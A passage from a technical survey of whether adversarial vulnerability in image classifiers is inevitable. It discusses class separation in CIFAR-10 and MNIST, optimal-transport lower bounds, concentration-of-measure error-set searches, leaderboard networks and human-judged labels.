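|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
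| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps in some pixel value, while an attacker with the usual budget can close a gap of only 16. SVHN has the smallest margin, with its closest differently labeled images 1.5 times as far apart as they need to be. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is about a third of the 4/255 customary for ImageNet, but even at 4/255 the closest images with different labels are nearly six times as far apart as they need to be.

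Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a classifier that is accurate, robust and smooth. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. For an input x, give each class the score

distance from x to the nearest image of the class, divided by r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. A real image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. This is the same nearest-class rule as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, with the added observation that its scores never change abruptly near the data.

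Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not intrinsic but results from current training methods. To check that ordinary networks can be both accurate and robust, they trained some on the test images as well as the training images. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack. Without the test images, the same training method reached only 83.87%, and 41.75% under attack. The first result shows that a network can fit these 60,000 images robustly, but not that it can classify new photographs robustly.

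### Matching the images that an attacker can confuse

A single close pair is enough to break separation, however little it matters for overall accuracy. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated how much robustness such pairs cost. Take k images from each of two classes and link two images of different classes whenever they lie within 2ε of each other. Under attack, every classifier fails on at least one image of each linked pair. To avoid counting the same failure twice, choose as many links as possible so that no image belongs to more than one. If this matching contains m pairs, then

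smallest possible adversarial risk = m/(2k).

For example, if one cat is linked to two horses and there are no other links, m is 1, because a classifier can give up on the cat and get both horses right. No classifier can do better than this formula. Some classifier always achieves it, because a classical theorem on matchings between two groups guarantees a set of m images that includes at least one image from every link, and a classifier can give up on those m and label all the others robustly.

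For continuous distributions, optimal transport replaces the matching. The aim is to move the probability of one class onto the other while moving as little of it as possible farther than 2ε. If C is the smallest fraction that must move farther than 2ε, the smallest possible risk for two equally common classes is (1 − C)/2. Pydi and Jog (2019) independently proved a similar result in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*.

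This approach avoids the main premises of both inevitability arguments. It doesn't assume that the classifier makes ordinary errors, and it doesn't require concentration of measure or a density bound. It uses the corrupted-instance definition of risk, which compares the classifier's output with the original image's label.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For handwritten 3s and 7s under ℓ∞ attacks, the unavoidable loss is zero until the budget reaches 0.5, where it jumps to one half because a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image. For the CIFAR-10 classes of cats and horses, the loss stays at zero until the budget exceeds 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. Prescott and colleagues therefore call the bound uninformative for ℓ∞ attacks. Yang and colleagues' distances, which cover all ten classes and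 the full training set, imply that the loss stays at zero up to a budget of 0.106, still more than three times the usual one.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many classes, where knowing which pairs of images an attacker can confuse is no longer enough to determine the best possible accuracy. Suppose an attacker can confuse any two of three equally likely images from three classes. If the attacker can turn all three into the same image, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. Otherwise, a classifier can pick at random between the two possible classes and be right half the time.

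The general solution is a linear program. Let p_v be the probability of image v, and q_v the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The best possible robust accuracy is the largest value of

The highest accuracy any classifier can achieve under attack on a finite set of labelled images is the maximum of Σ p_v·q_v, where p_v is the probability of drawing image v and q_v is the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack. Every q_v must be at least 0, and the q_v must sum to at most 1 over each group of differently labelled images that an attacker can make identical.

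With ten classes, the number of groups of confusable images grows too fast for an exact solution, so Dai and colleagues counted only groups of up to four. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million such groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the lower bound on the loss obtained from pairs. An upper bound calculated by a different method nearly equals the lower bound at small budgets.

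On the full training sets of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the unavoidable loss is zero at an ℓ2 budget of 2, four times the customary budget for CIFAR-10. At 3, the confusable groups make some loss unavoidable for CIFAR-10. Among networks with proven guarantees, the best that Dai and colleagues found had a loss of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2, so collisions between these images cannot explain that loss.

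### From a sample to the distribution

The distances and matchings describe finite sets of images. The best classifier for a sample only has to get those images right, so its risk on them is, on average, no higher than the lowest risk possible on the whole distribution. A positive loss in a large sample is therefore evidence that no classifier can reach zero loss on the whole distribution, but a loss of zero in the sample doesn't show that one can.

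Two classes of television static show how misleading a sample can be. Each image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.25. The average brightness is 0.5105 in one class and 0.4895 in the other. A classifier that averages all the values is right 99% of the time. But an attacker can make the two distributions identical by darkening every value of the brighter class and brightening every value of the darker class by 0.0105. No classifier can then do better than guessing, although each value has changed by less than three brightness steps. This example is a special case of a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues, which gives the exact minimum loss for two Gaussian classes with the same spread.

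In a sample of 50,000 such images, the closest two from different classes would lie about 0.96 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or 46 times 2ε. The separation test would show a wide gap and the matching would give a loss of zero, although the true minimum loss is one half.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had used a similar Gaussian example to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Yang and colleagues correctly object that its classes are not separated. They also object that it needs a budget larger than the separation in real data allows, but here they are comparing two different quantities. The example depends on the distance between class averages, whereas they measured the distance between the nearest images. In the static example, the nearest images are 46 times as far apart as the averages.

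Yang and colleagues' experiment with random labels shows the same problem in real photographs. After random relabelling, the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.125 apart, about twice the required 0.063. MNIST also stayed separated at its budget of 0.1. By the separation argument, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these labels too, but it could only memorise them and would be useless on new images. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Most of the measured distance therefore reflects how far apart any two photographs lie, whatever they show. Random relabelling does produce collisions in SVHN, where the labels matter more, and in Restricted ImageNet, where duplicate images cause them.

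More data would reduce the distances, but very slowly. If two classes shared a 20-dimensional region, roughly the dimension that several estimates give for CIFAR-10 classes, the closest distance between them would shrink in proportion to N^(−1/10), where N is the number of images. Reducing it from 0.212 to 0.063 would take about 200,000 times as many images, or some 10 billion. A sample of CIFAR-10's size could easily miss such an overlap.

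The choice of norm adds to the difficulty. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so one faulty white pixel on a black background puts two otherwise identical photographs at the maximum distance of 1. Two pictures of the same cat can also be far apart if one is shifted slightly to the side. This doesn't affect the theorem, since the attacker's budget uses the same norm. But a large distance doesn't show that two pictures differ in content, and a search for close neighbours will miss many near-copies with conflicting labels. Xiong and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have no standard way to measure class separation in real datasets.

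Mislabelled and duplicated images cause the opposite error. Yang and colleagues found one SVHN picture that appeared twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and three Restricted ImageNet pictures that each appeared as both a cat and a dog. The distance within each pair is zero, so neither dataset is separated at any budget if these pairs are included. Yang and colleagues left them out, along with a few very noisy images. The matching method handles these pairs better, because each forces only one error. These errors amount to about 0.001% of the training images in either dataset, too few to matter for robust accuracy.

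Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances do not prove separation for the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training images. The static classes would also pass that check. Pal and colleagues have a similar reservation about the transport experiments and their own calculation for the CIFAR-10 test set. They ranked the test images by distance to their nearest neighbour, kept the most isolated ones and applied Theorem 3.1 to those. This guarantees a robust classifier for the test set, but they caution that the real distribution might be far more complex. They expect real images to be separated because a small change to a picture of a dog does not make people see a cat. This argument depends on human judgement rather than measured distances.

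*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also distinguishes fitting a sample robustly from classifying new images robustly. It argues that the difficulty is finding robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the most probable class for every input, so it makes the fewest ordinary errors. If classes overlap, it may still be easy to attack. Yang and colleagues cite several works for the point that this classifier is not robust in general, including Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss's *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020).

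One way this can happen is that one class varies much less than another in some direction. Suppose two equally common classes are both centred at zero along that direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 for class A and 1 for class B. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns everything within about 0.03 of zero to class A and misclassifies 1.3% of images. But a change of 0.031 can push any class A image out of this band, so the classifier fails on about 52% of images under attack. Widening the band to 0.06 on each side raises ordinary errors to 2.4% but reduces failures under the same attack to 3.8%. Photographs vary very little in most directions, so differences of this kind between real classes are plausible.

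*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves a general version. Suppose that, for every Bayes-optimal classifier, some share of images lies within ε of a point where the classifier's label changes. Then, if the overall score gives robustness enough weight, some other classifier scores better than all of them. The proof uses a classifier that gives every input the same label, which no attack can change. It therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that a useful compromise exists.

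How much accuracy a classifier must give up for robustness depends on the data. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues derived the best robust classifiers for Gaussian classes and found that the trade-off grows when some classes are more common than others. Take two classes on a line, with averages at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are equally common, the best cut is midway between them for any perturbation limit below 2, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. If one class is nine times as common as the other, allowing perturbations of up to 1 moves the best cut further into the rare class, and ordinary errors rise from 1.2% to 1.9%. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows through examples that the most robust boundary is often near the Bayes-optimal one. Equally robust classifiers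 can differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing the most accurate of them can reduce the loss.

When classes are separated, a classifier can be Bayes-optimal whatever it does in the empty space between them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, defines adversarial examples in a way that takes account of the altered image's true label. Under this definition, a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but otherwise it can have them in any region without data. In that case the nearest-class rule is Bayes-optimal, but so is a classifier that is right only on the data surface.

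## Whether the bounds bind at real error rates and perturbation sizes

Separated classes would allow a perfectly robust classifier, but nobody has built one. Every trained network makes some ordinary mistakes, and the error-set form of the argument needs only those mistakes and concentration of measure. How much it limits robustness on photographs depends on the smallest possible error rate under attack for a classifier with a given ordinary error rate. For a classifier that errs on 5% of CIFAR-10 images, that minimum is between 5% and about 6.3% under the customary ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The most robust networks fail on about 25% of images under the same attack.

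### A model with independent pixels

The bound would bind if pixel values were independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the rough figure assumed earlier for CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 would then be two standard deviations, and the spherical Gaussian formula would give the results below.

| Ordinary error rate | Least adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 | Risk divided by error rate | Budget that puts half of all images at risk |
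|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 13 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 37% | 37 | 0.58 |
| 0.5% | 28% | 56 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 138 | 0.77 |
| One in a million | 0.3% | about 3,000 | 1.19 |

A low error rate alone does not remove the effect. Cutting the error rate fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, cuts the risk less than five-fold. These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation of 0.25. A 1% error set grows to 57% if the standard deviation is 0.2, and to 25% if it is 0.3.

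Real networks do better than the independent-pixel model allows. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that correctly labels 97.00% of CIFAR-10 test images, and 86.06% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. If pixels were independent, a 3% error rate would force the network to fail on at least 55% of images under these attacks, but AutoAttack made it fail on only 14%. For the model to hold, AutoAttack would have to have missed adversarial examples for about 41% of the test set. Photographs must therefore be much less concentrated than independent pixels.

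### Searching for error sets that grow slowly

To show that concentration does not make high adversarial risk inevitable, it is enough to find one set of images whose probability grows slowly as the set is expanded. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for such sets in 2019, using a different shape for each norm.

For ℓ2 attacks, the error set was a union of balls centred on training images. The balls were added one at a time, each placed to keep the set's growth under expansion as small as possible. Expanding the set by ε adds ε to every radius. On CIFAR-10, a set of five balls held 5.14% of the test images and grew to 5.83% when expanded by 0.49, almost exactly the usual perturbation limit. A similar set grew from 5.12% to 6.56% when expanded by 0.98. The independent-pixel model predicts growth from 5.14% to 63% at 0.49.

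To match growth this slow, a spherical Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 8 in every direction, roughly thirty times that of a single pixel. Overall brightness illustrates how images can vary so much along one direction. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values alters each by 0.009, or about 2.3 brightness steps. If a classifier failed only on the darkest 5% of photographs, an attacker with that budget could darken very few others enough to make it fail.

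For ℓ∞ attacks, the researchers drew boxes around dense clusters of images and counted everything outside the boxes as an error, so expanding the error set shrinks the boxes. With 40 boxes, expanding the CIFAR-10 error set by 8/255 increased it from 5.94% to 18.13% of images.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also set the size of the error set to match the adversarially trained network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. That network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 12.70% on unaltered images and 52.96% under attack, while the search found a set that grew from 14.22% to only 29.21%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the gap was much smaller. The error rate of Madry's network rose from 1.20% to 10.70%, and the best set grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this to mean that the MNIST network was close to the intrinsic limit.

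Errors in such a search mostly make concentration look stronger than it is. Any set whose growth the researchers measure on test images is a valid example, even if another set would grow less, so the results are upper limits on the risk that concentration makes unavoidable. There were signs of such errors here. The CIFAR-10 set grew to 18.13% of the test images but only 13.69% of the training images, so the boxes had partly overfitted the training set.

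### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with a single flat cut. Everything on one side of it is an error. A half-space has far fewer parameters to fit than 40 boxes, and the distance from any image to it has an exact formula. If the half-space consists of the images x with w·x + b ≤ 0, the ℓ∞ distance from an image outside it is

(w·x + b) / Σ|wᵢ|.

The researchers chose the weights w by computing the principal components of the images, raising each component's entries to various powers, and keeping the cut that grew least.

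The first test of both methods used 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the right answer is known. An error set with 5% probability must grow to at least 25.95% when expanded by one standard deviation in ℓ∞ distance. The half-space search found a set that grew to 26.37%. The set found using boxes grew to 89.75%, although it started slightly larger. The next table compares the two methods on test images from real datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing.

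| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Growth of the best set of boxes | Growth of the best half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
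| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raises the estimated intrinsic robustness from about 82% to more than 93%. It also overturns the earlier interpretation of MNIST, where the risk due to concentration is at most 1.75% at a similar error rate. Madry's network, at 10.70%, was therefore far from the limit.

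A better search could hardly change the conclusion for CIFAR-10. Expanding a 5% error set can't make it smaller, so the true minimum size after expansion lies between 5% and about 6.3%. Prescott and colleagues fitted each cut on half of the dataset and measured it on the other half, about 30,000 images, so the upper figure has a standard error of only roughly 0.14 percentage points.

The ℓ∞ result fits the earlier example of errors defined by one dark pixel. If that pixel's values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, the error set would grow from 5.22% to about 6.7% at 8/255, close to the 6.28% that the search found. Using a weighted sum of pixels instead can't increase the spread relative to how far the attacker can shift the sum, because the sum's standard deviation divided by Σ|wᵢ| never exceeds the standard deviation of the most variable pixel.

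This reasoning extends to ImageNet, for which neither study gives an estimate. Bunzel lists 78.80% ordinary and 62.12% robust accuracy for the most robust ImageNet network at a perturbation size of 4/255, so it errs on 21.2% of unaltered images and 37.9% under attack. An error set that depends on only one pixel and contains 21.2% of images would grow to about 23% under the same bell-curve assumption, regardless of resolution.

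### The best networks of 2025 and 2026

Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse, but that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack adapted to the component that MeanSparse adds lowers it to 73.10% on RobustBench. The top network on that leaderboard, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million additional synthetic images, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as the leader. Wu and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy, 95.76% on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

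The table compares these networks with the strongest bound that concentration could impose at the same error rate. The last column extrapolates the growth that the two searches measured near a 5% error rate to other error rates, assuming that the images are normally distributed across the cut.

| Network | Budget | Errors without attack | Failures under attack | Upper estimate of the failures that concentration forces |
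|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on the leaderboard | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 5.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Madry, 2018 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.9% | 56.0% | 15% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 7.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 4.2% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| MeanSparse, ℓ2 version | ℓ2 0.5 | 4.5% | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ2 0.5 | 3.0% | 13.9% | 3.5% |

The ordinary network and the half-space both have an error rate of 5.22%. Under attack, the network misclassifies every test image, while the half-space's error rate rises by about one percentage point. The attack raises the error rate of Bartoldson's network by 20 points, of which concentration explains at most about 1.2.

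Networks on the ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 can have nearly the same error rate but very different robustness, which would not be possible if the bound were binding. Madry's network labels 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under attack. A 2021 network trained with 100 million synthetic images labels 87.50% of unaltered images correctly and 63.38% under attack. Robust training also tends to add ordinary mistakes, whereas under a binding bound, networks would have to make fewer of them to become more robust. Bunzel found that the robust networks on the leaderboard label on average 7.6 percentage points fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

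Lower error rates loosen the bound further, though slowly. The best ordinary networks misclassify 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and at that error rate the half-space estimate of the risk at 8/255 is about 0.65%. At an error rate of zero, only the optimal-transport bounds from the previous section would remain. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that these apply "even to classifiers which have zero test-error", but they were zero on the CIFAR-10 training images at the customary perturbation budgets.

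### Whether a network could have such errors

The searches do not show that a robust classifier can be learned. Prescott and colleagues turn a half-space into a classifier by taking the ground-truth labelling and giving a wrong answer everywhere inside the half-space. This classifier is right by definition on every other image, including every perturbed one. The construction therefore assumes correct answers on perturbed images, which trained networks often get wrong. Both groups say that a learning algorithm might never find such a classifier.

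The error sets are also unlike the mistakes networks make. A network's mistakes tend to fall on unusual or ambiguous pictures scattered among the others, not on all the dark photographs and none of the bright ones. The next section covers a refinement that allows only error sets made up of images whose labels people are unsure about.

Searching among error sets that a network could produce would be more informative. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, but the results on training images did not carry over to new ones. They know of no theorem that would bound this difference. A network can be simple enough to generalise while the ε-expansion of its error set is far more complicated.

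A second half-space that Gilmer and colleagues cut through MNIST shows how much the arrangement of errors matters. They cut it across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contains only 0.01% of the images, but its average ℓ2 distance from the digits is just 0.084. Their first half-space, described earlier, contains 100 times as many errors but is nearly 80 times as far away. A very accurate network can therefore be fragile without any concentration of measure.

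The measurements show that an error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 does not by itself imply a high adversarial risk at the usual perturbation sizes. These searches can't determine whether learnable classifiers face some other limit.

### Errors on noisy images

Defenders of the geometric explanation can reply that error on the test set is the wrong error rate to use. A network that errs on 5% of clean photographs may err much more often on slightly altered ones, which an attacker is free to use. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) develops this reply into a theorem and a set of experiments.

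They take one correctly classified photograph and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The noisy copies form a spherical Gaussian around the photograph, so concentration of measure holds exactly, whatever the distribution of photographs looks like. If the network errs on a share μ of the copies, at least half of the copies lie within ℓ2 distance

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away from the original photograph. If the network errs on 1% of the copies, half of them lie within 0.23 of an error. To push that distance beyond the customary budget of 0.5, the network could err on no more than about three copies in ten million.

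Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. They also compared the error rates of five networks in noise with the distance from noisy images to the nearest error they could find. All five were close to the theoretical limit, so the bound binds on noisy images, although it does not on clean photographs.

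The theorem covers the noisy copies of a photograph but not the photograph itself. For the original, the researchers use the approximation that if the boundary of the error set is flat, the nearest error is also −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away. They measured the noise level at which each test image reaches a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient attack. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained with noise. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, where errors were farther away than predicted.

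Single images can depart widely from the flat-boundary rule. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the rule predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Madry's MNIST network departs from the rule in a different way, because it became more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate on noisy images.

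The link between the two kinds of error still helps in judging defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that attackers had since broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise. A defence that raises measured robustness without improving accuracy in noise is therefore suspect.

The reply does not establish inevitability, because its first premise is that the network errs on noisy copies, and the theorem does not imply this. Adversarial training reduces such errors. Some errors would be unavoidable with enough noise to make the picture unrecognisable, but people don't ask a classifier to be robust on such images. The average of 77.5% also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across photographs. The theorem applies separately to the noisy copies of each photograph, so if the network fails on nearly all copies of some photographs and almost none of the others, the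 theorem implies nothing about the others.

Ford and colleagues explain why the networks they tested were fragile, given how those networks behave in noise. That shifts the question from the geometry of photographs to why networks generalise poorly to noisy images.

### Larger budgets

The usual perturbation budgets are small, and a person would still recognise most photographs after much larger changes. Since every error set grows with ε, the bound must bind once ε is large enough. The measurements suggest that for CIFAR-10 this happens only at values of ε too large to matter, at least for changes measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance.

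An ℓ∞ expansion of 8/255 moves the edge of the best half-space by about 0.09 standard deviations, and one of 16/255 moves it by about 0.18. If the shift kept growing in proportion to the budget, a 5% error set would reach half of all images at a budget of about 0.56. Pixel values are bounded and do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. But at 0.5 an attacker can already turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, and the assumption that the true label survives the change fails well below that budget.

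If a 5% error set grew at the same rate as the sets of balls, it would need an ℓ2 budget of about 13 to reach half of all images, which typically have a length of about 30. At a budget of 3, it would reach about 10%. Dai and colleagues found that collisions between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes already make some loss unavoidable at 3. Overlap between the classes may therefore limit robustness at smaller budgets than concentration does.

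Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits cover only some of the attacks that matter. An attacker might also rotate a picture, shift it or change its lighting, and an error set that grows slowly under small pixel changes could grow quickly under these. For example, if a classifier fails on the darkest 5% of photographs, an attacker who is allowed to dim the lights can reach that set from almost any photograph, even though the change is very large in ℓ2 distance.

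## Human perception as the standard for the correct label

The bounds so far compare a classifier with a ground-truth labelling of the whole pixel cube. The inevitability argument also assumes that perturbations within the budget ε are too small to change the correct label. For images, correct labels come only from human judgement, and people have judged only a tiny share of the perturbed images that the theorems cover. Where researchers have tested this assumption with people, it fails badly for MNIST at the budgets used in experiments but holds much better for CIFAR-10. After an attack of 8/255 on one of the most robust networks, people could no longer identify about 7% of the test images.

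### Inputs without a correct label

Some classification tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have answers that don't depend on human opinion (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). Labeling an unaltered photograph comes close, because a cat either was or wasn't in front of the camera. An altered photograph no longer records a real scene, so only viewers' opinions can determine what it depicts.

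Most of the cube looks like static, which people would not assign to any class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, account for this with a labelling that gives each input either a class or, if people would refuse to label it, a "garbage class". Most classifiers have no garbage class and will label static as a frog or a truck. Whether that counts as an error is a matter of convention. The convention doesn't affect ordinary test error, since no test image is static, but it determines whether a classifier is wrong when it assigns a class to an attacked photograph that no longer looks like anything.

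Human judgement is also a matter of degree. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) had 40 people sort pictures that could pass for a duck or a rabbit, or for an elephant or a rabbit. Any ground-truth labelling of such pictures needs a sharp line between the classes, and different people would draw it in different places. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) found that, for images near the class boundaries of neural networks, the time people took to classify them correlated with how much their answers varied.

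### One altered image under three definitions

Suppose people and a classifier both label a photograph "horse", and an attack within the budget turns it into a picture that people call a deer. Whether the altered picture is an adversarial example then depends on which of the three definitions identified by Diochnos and colleagues is used.

| Classifier's answer for the altered picture | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
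|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | No | Yes | No |
| Deer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frog | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If people see no animal in the altered picture, the error-region definition cannot be applied, while the other two still can. RobustBench compares the classifier's output with the original label, as in the corrupted-instance definition. So if an altered picture of a horse looks like a deer to people, RobustBench counts "deer" as an error and "horse" as correct.

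Arun Suggala and colleagues objected to this kind of scoring in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They introduce a reference labeller g, which for pictures is human vision. A perturbation δ of an image x counts against a classifier f only if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = g(x) = g(x + δ), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

In the horse example, none of the three answers counts, not even "frog", because the attack changed what people see.

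Under this definition, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict if g is Bayes-optimal. The adversarial risk of g is zero because g can't disagree with itself, so g minimizes both standard and adversarial risk. Any classifier with the same weighted sum of the two risks as g must therefore also be Bayes-optimal. Under the usual definition, Suggala and colleagues need the earlier premise about ε to get the same result, namely that the Bayes-optimal label never changes within ε of an image. If g is not Bayes-optimal, the conflict returns, because a heavier weight on robustness favours agreement with g over accuracy.

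The redefinition weakens the class-volume form of the inevitability argument, which guarantees only that a point with a different predicted label lies nearby. For a perfect classifier, that point belongs to another class, so it no longer counts as an adversarial example. The redefinition weakens the error-set form less, because that form guarantees a misclassified point nearby, which still counts whenever people would give it the same label as the original image.

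### Attacks that change the human label

Most attacks try to change a network's answer while the image looks the same to people. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for small changes that alter the label people give an image but not the network's answer. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest such change to an image x. If a network labels x correctly and keeps that answer for every change up to some larger ε, it must mislabel the changed image. A network that is robust only up to ε*(x) avoids this error, but it may still fail on larger changes in other directions that people would ignore.

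A distance that matched human perception would remove the dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no mistakes.

Researchers used MNIST to test whether small changes to a digit can change the label people give it. An ℓ∞ budget limited how much any pixel could change. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit from another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

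One of the networks they tested came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which people no longer accepted. Among the digits that people labeled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none.

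A network can be this stable because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and that ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect this clue, although people would never identify an 8 that way.

These results limit what we can conclude from earlier measurements of MNIST. The digits in the dataset are far enough apart for a classifier to get a perfect score at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Yet for at least a fifth of digits, an image that people read as a different digit lies within 0.3. Images from different classes in a dataset can therefore be much further apart than the smallest change that alters the class people see. Concentration forces hardly any extra risk at this budget, so on MNIST the premise about labels fails at budgets well below those at which concentration has much effect.

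For photographs, the examples that Tramèr and colleagues collected involve larger changes than usual. An ℓ2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, whereas the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images, about three times the usual limit, reliably fooled people.

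### Photographs on which people disagree

People don't always agree even about unaltered photographs. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, published a dataset called CIFAR-10H, which gives the share of people who chose each label for every CIFAR-10 test image. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these shares into a score for each image:

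label uncertainty = 1 − (share who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label, 0.2 if 90% choose it and 10% choose one alternative, 1 if people split evenly between the two, and 2 if everyone chooses the alternative. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1.

Networks tend to fail on the images that people find hard. The average uncertainty score is below 0.1 over the whole test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that robust networks on the leaderboard misclassify. In Zhang and Evans's experiments, the images that more accurate networks misclassified had higher uncertainty scores.

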